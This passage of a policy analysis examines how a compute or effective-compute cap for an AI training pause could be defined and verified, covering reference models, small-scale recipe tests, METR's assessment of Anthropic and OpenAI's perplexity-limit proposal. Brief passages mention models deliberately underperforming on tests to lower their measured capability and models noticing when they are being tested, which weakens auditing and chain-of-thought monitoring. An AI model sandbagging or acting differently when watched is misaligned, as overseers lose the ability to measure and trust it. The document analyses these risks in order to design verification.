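All of these triggered testing. Unlike a cap, which requires a developer to stop, they allowed training to continue if the tests found nothing alarming. The intervals also left room for disagreement about when testing was due. In October 2024 Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether a comprehensive assessment was needed. In a discussion of the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic objected that "routinely" set no deadline, and a commenter replied that the policy already guaranteed an assessment at least every six months. A pause law would need to state who makes the comparison and by what date.

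### Thresholds tied to the largest run

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, studied thresholds that follow the largest training run, which they call frontier-connected thresholds. In the rule they sketch, a regulator looks up the largest existing model every three months. Developers then face extra reporting duties for any model they train in the next three months with at least a tenth of that model's compute. Kumar and Manning forecast how many models this would capture compared with fixed thresholds:

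| Threshold | Models captured (median forecast) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 165 in total by the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 81 in total by the end of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| Within about 3-fold of the largest run | 6 to 8 a year | 2 to 17 |
| Within 10-fold of the largest run | 14 to 16 a year | 6 to 35 |
| Within about 30-fold of the largest run | 20 to 24 a year | 11 to 55 |

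Fixed thresholds capture more new models every year. Based on the medians, about 22 new models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028. The number captured each year by a threshold tied to the frontier hardly changes, which suits a regulator with limited staff.

That steadiness follows from the assumptions. Kumar and Manning assume that developers divide compute among large and small models in similar proportions each year, with about 90% going to runs at least a tenth the size of the largest, and that the largest run takes between 5% and 50% of the year's total. If it takes 16%, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, the total is 6.25 times the largest run, and the runs at least a tenth its size share about 5.6 times its compute. If those runs average four-tenths of its size, there are 14 of them, however fast compute is growing. The real count varied more, from 7 to 19 a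 year between 2020 and 2023, although the model's intervals for those years contain all four values.

Kumar and Manning point out that the choice between a fixed threshold and one tied to the frontier depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from closeness to the frontier. A pause is usually meant to keep models below an absolute level of capability, so it matters much less whether the number of models the threshold captures stays steady.

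No government had adopted such a rule when Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024. The EU and the United States had both chosen fixed numbers that officials could update. The EU's AI Act also contains a moving standard. A general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of "the most advanced" models, which Heim and Koessler take to mean the most advanced at any given time. If a pause froze the frontier, that standard would become a fixed level of capability. Better algorithms would not weaken it, though they would still weaken the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold that accompanies it.

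Percentile rules respond to a similar worry, that compute thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Hooker raised it in a 2024 critique, which Heim and Koessler discuss. A threshold at, say, the 95th percentile of recent models would move without being amended. But its level would depend heavily on which models the regulator counted. In a list of 100 notable models, the top 5% is five models. If the regulator adds 900 small models trained by hobbyists, the top 5% becomes fifty models, and the threshold drops even though nobody's largest model has changed. Kumar and Manning's data come from a similarly selective list, which includes models only if they are, for example, widely cited, expensive or heavily used.

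A further proposal, never adopted, would have adjusted the 10²⁶ FLOP reporting threshold in the now-revoked US executive order for algorithmic efficiency. Regulators would estimate what a run of that size achieves with standard methods. A company would have to report if it used that much compute, or if it used less but had methods good enough to reach the same capability. With a method ten times as efficient, the reporting threshold would be 10²⁵ FLOP. This amounts to a limit on effective compute, though the proposal did not call it that.

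### The same rules in a pause

A cap set as a multiple of the largest existing model's training FLOP rises only when someone trains a larger model. Nobody does that during a pause, so the cap stays fixed and, like any fixed cap, allows more capable models as algorithms become more efficient.

If the cap is a tenth of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP model from the earlier example, it is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Before the pause, a cap on raw FLOP rises with the largest runs, at about fourfold a year. Once the pause begins, the cap stays at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a permitted run matches the old frontier model after one year.

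A limit on effective compute behaves differently. Let F be the reference model's training FLOP, m the permitted multiple, and A the efficiency multiplier of a developer's methods, measured against the reference recipe. The most FLOP the developer may then use is

permitted FLOP = m × F / A

With m at a tenth, the developer may use 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start, when A is 1. Once methods are ten times as efficient, the limit falls to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and permitted capability has not risen. This has the same result as the falling cap in the previous section, but it uses measured progress instead of a forecast. A sudden discovery would lower the limit at once, rather than leave a forecast schedule years behind. Two developers could also face different FLOP limits on the same day, because the one with better methods would get less compute.

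The effect of better methods alone is easiest to see with the companies' old testing intervals. If a developer keeps its training FLOP unchanged while its methods improve g-fold a year, it passes a trigger of m times the reference after

12 × log m / log g months

The table gives the result for the three intervals. The last two columns also include 4.2-fold annual growth in training compute, the pre-pause rate.

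| Trigger | 3× a year, FLOP fixed | 10× a year, FLOP fixed | 3× a year, FLOP growing | 10× a year, FLOP growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× effective compute | 7.6 months | 3.6 months | 3.3 months | 2.2 months |
| 4× effective compute | 15.1 months | 7.2 months | 6.6 months | 4.5 months |
| 6× effective compute | 19.6 months | 9.3 months | 8.5 months | 5.8 months |

A developer whose methods improve tenfold a year therefore passes a fourfold trigger in about seven months without using any more compute. A trigger set in raw FLOP would not be reached. Which column applies depends partly on how the law measures effective compute. If it used only held-out loss, the basis of the threefold rate, a fourfold gain might not register until fifteen months had passed, although the capabilities of concern had advanced that far in seven.

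Rank and percentile rules are less predictable. "No new model may rank among the twenty largest ever trained" becomes a fixed FLOP cap during a pause because the list stops changing. A cap at the 95th percentile of the past year's models can fall, since the largest pre-pause models drop out of the sample after a year and all new models are smaller. The percentile holds steady if developers all train at the limit, but drops if they also release many small models. These changes are unrelated to how efficient training methods have become, so a percentile rule is a poor choice for a pause.

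A cap at four times the strongest existing model would allow a stronger model on the first day of the pause. If the aim is to stop the frontier from advancing, the multiple should be below one. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could leave a margin of about tenfold for future post-training improvements, which makes a tenth a reasonable starting point.

### References that update

A cap set as a multiple of the strongest existing model can keep rising if the reference changes whenever someone trains a stronger one. Suppose a treaty permits up to four times the effective compute of the strongest existing model. Once a developer trains a model at that limit, it becomes the new reference, and the next model may have four times its effective compute. After four such steps, the strongest model has 256 times the effective compute of the original. With training FLOP held constant, developers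 can take all four steps in about 2.4 years if algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, or in about five years if it improves threefold a year.

Anthropic's 2025 policy had an updating reference of this sort. That made sense in a testing policy, because every fourfold step led to a new assessment and, if necessary, stronger safeguards. Changing the reference only after a comprehensive assessment was also a sensible precaution. If Anthropic had compared each model with its immediate predecessor, a series of 3.9-fold steps would never have reached the fourfold trigger. Four such steps would produce a 231-fold increase, and only the six-month rule would have prompted an assessment along the way.

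The steps can also compound downward. Suppose the cap is a tenth of the compute used by the largest model trained in the past year, and officials recalculate it annually. After the first year of the pause, the largest recent model used a tenth of the old frontier's compute, so the new cap is a hundredth of the old frontier. The cap keeps falling tenfold a year, which happens to match the middle of the working range for efficiency growth. If officials recalculated it quarterly from the past quarter's models, it would fall 10,000-fold a year. A drafter who wants a falling cap should set the rate explicitly rather than let it depend on how often the cap is recalculated.

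The efficiency-adjustable reporting proposal has a similar problem. Its advocates expected regulators to revise the baseline as advanced methods became standard. But if a method with a multiplier of 10 becomes the baseline, its multiplier returns to 1 and its threshold rises from 10²⁵ back to 10²⁶ FLOP. Measured against the original baseline, companies could then reach ten times the old level of effective compute before they had to report.

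The best remedy is for the law to name the reference model, its version and a date, and to state that later models never replace it. The drawback is that new models become harder to compare with the reference as it ages. Once methods are a thousand times as efficient, someone has to estimate how the old recipe would have performed at sizes nobody trained, and the new models may score close to 100% on the tests that suited the old one.

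Officials can avoid this by changing the reference model while keeping the cap at the same level. Suppose the cap is a tenth of model A's effective compute, and officials later find that model B, which is easier to test against, has a twentieth of A's. They can then restate the same cap as twice B's effective compute. Each conversion introduces some error, and the errors multiply. If every conversion made the cap 30% too generous, four of them would loosen it 2.9-fold, equivalent to about five and a half months of progress at tenfold a year. That is significant, but far smaller than 256-fold. Officials should therefore convert rarely, and check each new reference directly against the original where they can.

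### Secret training totals

Outsiders often have to estimate a closed model's training compute. If the best estimates for the reference model range from 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a cap at a tenth of its compute lies somewhere between 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That difference equals about seven months of algorithmic progress at tenfold a year. A company whose largest model sets the cap also has an incentive to overstate that model's training compute, whereas under a reporting rule it would gain by understating it.

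A verifier could determine the existing model's total training compute in private. It would check the developer's training records against the data-centre owner's logs and publish only the resulting cap. Companies might accept this more readily than they once would have. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei has called for a law that includes embedded evaluators with employee-like access to frontier companies. Such evaluators could confirm a FLOP figure fairly easily, provided the company kept the logs. Drafters should therefore require companies to preserve those records before the pause begins.

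Effective compute is harder to verify than raw compute because the verifier also has to know how good the training methods are. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use it for now. In a rough ranking of metrics, they rate it slightly above raw compute as an indicator of risk. But they rate raw compute high on ease of measurement, resistance to circumvention and external verifiability, and effective compute only medium on all three. Verifiers may need proprietary details to check it, and rivals could learn from published results how much a company's algorithms have improved. A company can also lower a new model's apparent effective compute by deliberately making it underperform on the tests.

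Another problem is that a developer learns a model's effective compute only by testing the model, and by then the forbidden capability may exist. Anthropic's original policy partly addressed this by testing during the training run. Under a cap, the verifier could likewise require developers to stop for tests at fixed points, with the last one well below the limit, though a half-trained model may not show everything the finished one can do. The alternative is to test the training recipe at small scale before the run starts.

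Heim and Koessler's advice concerns an initial filter, and it is less persuasive for a long pause. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year, a raw FLOP cap will permit a hundred times the intended effective compute after two years. Even a measurement of effective compute that was wrong by a factor of three would keep the cap much closer to its intended level. The sensible compromise is to publish a FLOP limit that falls over time by default, and to correct it using measurements of effective compute.

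### Disputes over the reference model

"The largest existing model" can refer to different models. In the data Kumar and Manning use, the largest model released in 2023 is Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the largest released in 2024 is GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A rule based on the largest run to date would use Gemini Ultra, while one based on the latest year's largest would use GPT-4o. The choice can change how many models a rule covers. With the 2024 reference fixed at GPT-4o's size, the forecast puts 31 models within tenfold of it that year, about twice as many as in each of the following years.

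The largest model may also be the wrong kind to base a cap on. In 2018 it was ResNet-101, an image network that accounted for about 78% of that year's training compute in the same data. Even among language models, the largest may not be the most capable. A cap set at a fraction of Grok 3's training FLOP would be much looser than one set at the same fraction of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, although the two models were similarly capable and a drafter might have chosen either to represent the same level of capability.

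A company might have an unreleased model larger than the one used to set the cap, or reveal one after the pause begins and argue that the cap should rise. If developers expect the cap to be based on the largest training run, each has a reason to start a very large one before the deadline.

A treaty can prevent most of these disputes by naming the model instead of describing it, and by including its agreed FLOP total in the text. The cut-off date should be earlier than the public announcement of the talks, so that nobody gains by rushing to train a larger model. The treaty should also specify whether the total includes post-training and synthetic data, and should rule out raising the cap if a larger secret model is discovered. A cap on raw FLOP then becomes an ordinary number, and the model matters only as the source of that number. If the cap is on effective compute, the verifier still needs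 the model or its training recipe to measure against.

### Advantage to the holder

The company that owns the reference model knows its training recipe, data and test results in detail. It can work out in advance how the verifier will score a new model, while its competitors have to guess. It can also distil the reference model into smaller ones or use it to generate training data. A cap below the reference model leaves these advantages in place and stops rivals from legally training an equal, so they may reasonably see the rule as protecting the leader.

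The objection is more serious between countries. According to Mathur, Amodei puts the general gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months. If the gap came entirely from better methods, and methods improve tenfold a year, it would correspond to a 3- to 10-fold difference in effective compute. If the cap were set at the level of the leading American model, Chinese developers could close the whole gap during the pause while American developers made no progress. If it were set at a tenth of that level, neither side could train a new frontier model, but American companies would keep their stronger existing models. Each government would want a different multiple, and China would also have to trust a measure that an American company controlled.

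A pause on training preserves some of the leader's advantage however the cap is defined, since existing models remain in use. A relative trigger also gives the leader control over the measurement, but a treaty can remove that advantage. Both sides could choose an open model a little behind the frontier, such as DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, whose weights anyone can download and test. Neither government would then need the other's permission to check a result. The limit would still be a multiple of the chosen model's effective compute, so a weaker reference wouldn't by itself make the cap tighter.

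Open weights are enough to compare finished models on the same tests, but repeating the training also requires the data, code and settings. Developers who publish weights often withhold some of these. The parties would have to obtain whatever is missing from the developer, or build their own reference recipe and agree to leave it unchanged.

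## Measuring the efficiency of a training recipe before the run

To enforce a limit on effective compute without waiting for the finished model, a verifier can train small models with the developer's recipe (the candidate) and with the reference recipe, and extrapolate from the results. The procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The parties freeze a reference recipe, including its code, its data and the rule for changing its settings with the size of the run.
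2. The verifier collects test text that no developer has seen and keeps it secret.
3. The developer hands over the candidate recipe in the same detail and states how much FLOP it wants to use.
4. The verifier trains models with both recipes at several small sizes and measures their held-out loss on the secret text.
5. The verifier fits a scaling law to each recipe's losses.
6. The candidate's curve gives a predicted loss for the full run, and the reference's curve gives the compute at which the reference would match it. Dividing that compute by the proposed FLOP gives the efficiency multiplier.

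AI labs routinely train small models and fit curves to their results to predict a larger model's loss. Anthropic, for example, keeps historical figures on its algorithmic efficiency and forecasts the metrics of future models. It showed the figures and the forecasts to outside evaluators for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The frozen reference, the secret test text and the use of the result to permit or forbid a run are only proposals.

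### From losses to a multiplier

The scaling law for each recipe is

L = E + A × C^(−a)

where L is held-out loss, C is training FLOP, E is the error that no model can remove, and A and a are constants fitted to the small runs. The difference L − E is the reducible loss. Solving for C gives

C = (A ÷ (L − E))^(1/a)

When calculated from the reference recipe's constants and the candidate's predicted loss, this C is the compute the reference would need to reach that loss. The verifier should use the same E for both recipes because E is a property of the test text. The verifier should also measure loss per character because recipes differ in how they split text into tokens.

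If both recipes have the same exponent a, the multiplier is simply

(reference's reducible loss ÷ candidate's reducible loss)^(1/a)

Suppose the candidate's reducible loss is 5% lower at equal FLOP. If a is 0.05, the multiplier is (1 ÷ 0.95)^20, or about 2.8. The multiplier is about 3.6 if a is 0.04 and about 2.4 if a is 0.06.

A small difference in loss therefore represents a lot of compute. If E is 1.9 and the reference's loss is 2.4, the 5% improvement lowers the loss by only 0.025, about 1% of the total. An error of 0.005 in measuring either loss would change the multiplier by about a fifth. The verifier should repeat at least some of the small runs with different random starting values to see how much the loss varies by chance.

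### Why small tests can mislead

The two recipes may have different exponents. In the table below, they perform identically at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and reducible loss is set to 1 there, but the reference has an exponent of 0.05 and the candidate 0.06.

| Training FLOP | Reference's reducible loss | Candidate's reducible loss | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.89 | 0.87 | 1.6 |
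| 10²⁰ | 0.79 | 0.76 | 2.5 |
| 10²² | 0.63 | 0.58 | 6.3 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.50 | 0.44 | 16 |

A verifier who tested only at 10¹⁸ FLOP would conclude that the candidate was no better than the reference, but at 10²⁴ FLOP it is about 16 times as efficient. A real example is the Transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM grows with compute.

The growing multiplier also complicates the calculation of how much FLOP to permit. If the limit on effective compute is 10²⁴, the candidate should be permitted 10²³ FLOP, because at that size it reaches the loss that the reference reaches at 10²⁴. Dividing the limit by 2.5, the multiplier measured at 10²⁰ FLOP, would permit a run of 4 × 10²³ FLOP. The multiplier at that size is about 13, so the run would have about five times the permitted effective compute. Dividing by 16, the multiplier at 10²⁴ FLOP, would be too strict, because the smaller permitted run has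 a smaller multiplier.

The parties can remove half of the extrapolation by training the reference once at the limit, before the pause begins, and keeping the model. The verifier then only has to predict whether the candidate's loss will fall below that model's measured loss. If the secret text leaks, the verifier can score the saved model on new text without training it again. The candidate's extrapolation also gets shorter as methods improve. When a recipe has a multiplier of 100, its largest permitted run is 10²² FLOP, and a verifier can do test runs close to that size.

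Fitting E from small runs is another source of error. If the true curve has an E of 1.9, a reducible loss of 1 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and an exponent of 0.05, a curve with an E of 1.7 can have the same loss and slope at that point. A few noisy runs nearby would hardly distinguish the two. By 10²⁴ FLOP, the curves differ by about 0.026 in loss, equivalent to a threefold difference in compute.

Experts can extrapolate badly even in good faith, as OpenAI's researchers did with the rule that the Chinchilla rule replaced. A developer under a cap also has a reason to mislead, since a lower multiplier lets it use more FLOP. It could submit settings that work poorly in small models but well in large ones. The verifier can reduce this risk by tuning the candidate's settings itself at each model size. It can also monitor the loss during the real run and stop the run if the loss falls faster than forecast.

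### How many test runs, and how large

Larger tests cost more but require less extrapolation. For a proposed run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the next table shows the cost of testing one recipe once at each tenfold step from 10¹⁸ FLOP up to a chosen maximum. The dollar figures are scaled down from MIRI's estimate of about a million dollars for a 10²⁴ FLOP run. The last column shows how far off the estimate of effective compute would be if the verifier knew the candidate's loss exactly at the largest test but had its exponent wrong by 0.005.

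| Largest test run | Total FLOP | Share of the full run | Rough cost | Error in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 0.01% | $110 | 2.5-fold |
| 10²¹ | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.1% | $1,100 | 2-fold |
| 10²² | 1.1 × 10²² | 1% | $11,000 | 1.6-fold |
| 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 11% | $110,000 | 1.3-fold |

Tuning multiplies the compute these tests need. If the verifier tries ten combinations of settings at every size, testing up to 10²² FLOP takes about 11% as much compute as the full run of 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a modest expense for a company planning a million-dollar run, and a government could reasonably charge it to the applicant. Stopping at 10²⁰ would save very little money and leave four factors of ten to extrapolate across instead of two. Tests up to 10²² therefore look like a sensible minimum for a run of this size.

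The verifier has less reason to test at 10²³, even though the error shrinks, because a test of that size is itself a serious training run. With an efficient enough recipe, it could produce the model that the limit is supposed to prevent. The verifier should start at the smallest size and check before each step up that the next model will stay under the limit.

### Whose data to use

The verifier could train both recipes on the reference recipe's data. This would isolate the effect of the candidate's design and training method without requiring the developer to reveal its data. But it would leave out gains from better data, which may be the largest source of efficiency improvements. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the newer model's recipe should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs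 don't look that different. A verifier who judged a recipe mainly by its code could miss most of the improvement.

For a cap, each recipe should run on its own data, because the developer will use that data in the real run. If the parties also want to know why efficiency is rising, they can test each design on each dataset, which takes twice as much compute.

The small runs must use a fair sample of the candidate's data. The verifier should draw it at random, because a developer could otherwise offer mediocre text for the test and save the best for the full run. If parameters and data grow equally with compute, as the Chinchilla rule recommends, a test with a hundredth of the full run's compute needs a tenth of its data, which is a lot of text. If the developer plans to use the same text several times in the full run, the small runs should repeat their sample as often, or they will overstate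 how well the recipe will perform.

Measured data quality also depends on what the test text contains. A model trained mainly for programming or mathematics may predict ordinary web pages slightly worse than the reference does but be far more capable in the subjects that concern the government. The verifier can divide the secret text by subject, calculate a multiplier for each and apply the highest one among the subjects of concern. This would sometimes penalise a harmless specialist model, but averaging the multipliers would let a developer offset a large gain in biology with a loss in poetry.

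Some improvements would hardly show up in this test. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists reinforcement learning among the changes that are "not really quantifiable" as efficiency. It describes methods that let models handle much longer documents as probably very important, but offers no way to quantify them. A test on short passages would miss that gain. Post-training needs a separate test, on a model large enough to learn from reward. The verifier could apply the developer's post-training and a frozen reference version to copies of the same existing model and compare the scores.

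### Recipes that use an existing model's outputs

A candidate recipe may include text written by a stronger teacher model, or distil the teacher directly. The verifier could add the teacher's training compute to the student's. That would discourage distillation, but it would also put almost any recipe with a frontier teacher over the limit, however weak the student. Developers now use so much model-written text that tracing all of it to its source would be very difficult.

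If the cap is meant to keep permitted models below a certain capability, the small tests should reflect how capable the student becomes. They should therefore include the teacher's outputs and count only the student's FLOP, so that the teacher's benefit appears as a higher multiplier. DistilBERT would get a multiplier of roughly 33, ignoring its small loss of capability.

Extrapolation is harder when a student model learns from a teacher, because the student can improve quickly at small sizes and then level off as it approaches the teacher's performance. A simple scaling law would then overestimate progress, and the verifier would rate the recipe too severely. This error is tolerable for safety, though it would frustrate developers. The test could instead underestimate progress if a developer used a weak teacher in it and a strong one in the real run. The verifier should require the developer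 to name the teacher and freeze its outputs along with the rest of the data. If the recipe generates new outputs during training, the verifier also has to freeze the teacher's weights.

### The margin for error

The verifier should lower the permitted FLOP to allow for errors in the rating. Suppose the rating could be off by a factor of 1.6 because of the exponent, 2 because of the choice of test text, and 1.2 because of random variation. Together, these errors come to a factor of about 2.4 if they are independent, or about 3.8 if they are all in the same direction.

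The larger figure is safer because a developer can run its own small tests on dozens of recipes, learn which of them the procedure underrates, and submit one of those, so the errors are no longer random. A fourfold margin would cover the worst combination in this example, but it would leave an honest developer with a quarter of the effective compute the limit is meant to allow, a loss equivalent to about seven months of progress at tenfold a year. The verifier could use a smaller margin for a recipe close to one it has already watched through a full run.

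This margin covers only errors in measurement, so the tenfold allowance for later post-training improvements still applies unless the verifier has tested post-training separately.

### Access and trade secrets

The verifier needs four kinds of access to do this. It needs the training code, to reproduce the small runs and confirm that the full run uses the same recipe, and the data, or at least the right to sample it. Logs from the developer's earlier experiments would show whether the developer has a better recipe that it did not submit, and what loss its staff expect from the full run. Interviews with those staff would help the verifier understand the logs and notice what is missing from them.

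Companies will object that this material is the most valuable thing they own. Rivals would save years of work if an inspector leaked it or left to work for one of them. Under a pause, secrecy is also partly in the public interest. A leaked recipe would make every developer who obtained it more efficient, including those running hidden clusters, and so weaken the cap that the inspection was meant to support.

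One reply is to test the recipe in a secure facility. The developer brings it to a small cluster with no outside connection, inspectors run the tests, and only an agreed set of numbers leaves the facility. At MIRI's assumed training speed, sixteen H100s could complete the series up to 10²² FLOP in just over eight days, or in about twelve weeks if inspectors tested ten combinations of settings at every size. A larger cluster would be faster and could serve many applicants.

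Alternatively, the developer could run the tests itself while inspectors observe. The inspectors would choose the data samples and settings, and record a digital fingerprint of the code and data, a short string that changes if anyone alters the files. When the full run starts, they would check that the fingerprints match. The developer would give each small model to the inspectors for scoring, so that the secret text never reached the developer's machines. This exposes less of the recipe, but the developer controls the computers and might fake a result. Repeating one or two randomly chosen runs in a secure facility would make faking riskier.

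Neither arrangement solves the problem between countries. An American company will not want Chinese inspectors reading its code, and China has little reason to accept a multiplier calculated only by Americans. Both governments could approve a sealed machine that takes in a recipe and outputs only the test losses, but each would have to trust that the other had not tampered with it.

A developer's FLOP allowance can also reveal how efficient its training recipe is. Anyone who knows the allowance and the limit on effective compute can divide the limit by the allowance to get the efficiency multiplier, adjusted for the margin. Governments could keep each developer's allowance confidential or round it to the nearest factor of two.

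### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 gives some idea of how much access a company will grant voluntarily. METR examined how far AI systems were speeding up the company's research, which required some of the same material as rating a recipe for a proposed run would. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's summary of what Anthropic provided. This table compares this with what a verifier would need.

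| Material | What a verifier would need | What METR lists |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The complete training code | Counts of code lines and proposed changes |
| Data | Random samples of the training data | Figures on improvements in data efficiency |
| Logs | Losses and settings from earlier runs | Efficiency history, training compute, benchmark scores |
| Staff | Interviews on any relevant subject | About 15 interviews, excluding very sensitive topics |

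Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases because it considered it too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. A pause verifier would therefore need considerably more access than METR had.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. Benchmark scores had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought most of the acceleration now came from using AI in research.

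If that is right, better methods must account for the whole increase. Suppose efficiency had been rising tenfold a year while training compute grew 4.2-fold, and that benchmark scores rise steadily with the logarithm of effective compute. Progress 1.3 times as fast would then require efficiency to rise about thirtyfold a year, and progress twice as fast would require about 420-fold. METR does not give these figures, and the larger one is too uncertain to write into law. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, as METR acknowledges, and the benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. But even the smaller figure is outside the working range used earlier for a falling cap, which is a good reason to measure new recipes as they appear instead of relying on a rate chosen years before.

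Outside access also revealed information that Anthropic had not made public. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR read both versions and judged that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration.

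But outsiders can check little of METR's own work. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything not already public, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR says the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

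Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is fair, and would apply with more force during a pause. It justifies keeping the details from the public and from rivals, but not from a verifier or the other parties to a treaty, who would have to decide whether to trust the result.

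The case also shows why a verifier needs more than summaries or surveys. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Brinsa reports that in informal polls this October, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, far above METR's estimate for the company's progress. METR also changed its view of what might slow that progress several times as it received more detailed information, so an inspector who had stopped at the first set of documents might have reached a different conclusion.

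A pause law should therefore specify in advance what a developer may redact. The treaty parties could always receive the sizes of the test runs, the measured losses, the estimated multiplier with its error range, and a list of every request the developer refused. The code and data could stay confidential. Anthropic could decline a request from METR without stopping the assessment, but a developer that refused to let a verifier test its recipe should not get permission to train.

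## Measuring a trained model by held-out loss and benchmarks

Once a full-sized training run is under way, a verifier can measure the model itself, by its held-out loss or its benchmark scores, instead of forecasting its quality from test runs of models a hundred times smaller. Both measurements come late, because the model is already partly trained by then.

### What log-perplexity measures

Developers often report held-out loss as log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example sentence "I really like chocolate". For each word after the first, the tester records the probability the model gave that word based on the words before it. Suppose the model gives "really" a probability of 10% after "I", "like" 50% after "I really", and "chocolate" 5% after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.00. Their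 average, 2.0, is the log-perplexity.

Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, about 7.4. On average, the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among seven or so equally likely words. A model that predicted every word with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0. Real tests use tokens instead of whole words, and much more text.

### OpenAI's proposal

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers publish this number and agree on limits based on it. His OpenAI essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, also gives the company's figures since GPT-3.5. Companies normally keep such figures secret. The figures are for base models, before post-training, and the test text comes from OpenAI's internal codebase. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot of company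 code that OpenAI held out of training.

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, soon added a figure for the company's MAI-2 Base model. The table's third column is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Probability given to the correct token | Abilities Pachocki links to that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
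| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% | None given |
| A later OpenAI model | about 0.76 | 47% | New results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further "transformative" abilities, not yet known |

The model behind the first ChatGPT is ten percentage points away from one that solves problems mathematicians had long thought about. Pachocki says nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky that makes the same point more harshly. A limit of 0.70 would be a precaution, because nobody could tell from that number what a model at 0.69 could do.

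Pachocki wants developers to stay above the agreed level until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. He expects current auditing methods to work less well as log-perplexity falls toward 0.70, partly because models will more often notice that someone is testing them.

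Pachocki also thinks time is short, because AI systems could start producing rapid advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, much as they recently did in mathematics. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell steeply in 2026. He attributes most of that drop to long-term research and spending on compute, and a smaller part so far to automation.

Reuters found that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds that Pachocki didn't set a first limit or a date.

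### Why a loss limit catches better pre-training

A loss limit restricts the result of pre-training, regardless of how much compute was used. If a new training recipe is ten times as efficient, the developer reaches the limit with a tenth of the FLOP and has to stop there. The limit never has to change, and nobody has to forecast the rate of algorithmic progress.

TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2* reports Microsoft's claim that pre-training its model was 4 to 12 times as efficient, in FLOP, as pre-training DeepSeek V4 Pro Base. If this self-reported figure is right, a FLOP cap set at DeepSeek's total would have let Microsoft use 4 to 12 times DeepSeek's effective compute, while a limit set at DeepSeek's loss would have stopped Microsoft's run at between a twelfth and a quarter of DeepSeek's FLOP.

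This is the main argument of the people who welcomed the proposal. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, was unsure that perplexity is exactly the right metric for pacing AI development. Tenobrus still thought it much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to account for a very large part of the recent acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called it "a natural metric to track and create limits around in many potential pacing regimes".

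A loss is much harder to convert into effective compute than to use as a limit. The conversion in the previous section needs the irreducible error E, which Pachocki says OpenAI doesn't know for this text. If the scaling exponent is 0.05, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 corresponds to 37 times more effective compute when E is 0, about 280 times when E is 0.3, and about 9,000 times when E is 0.5. A treaty should therefore state the limit as a loss, without converting it to effective compute.

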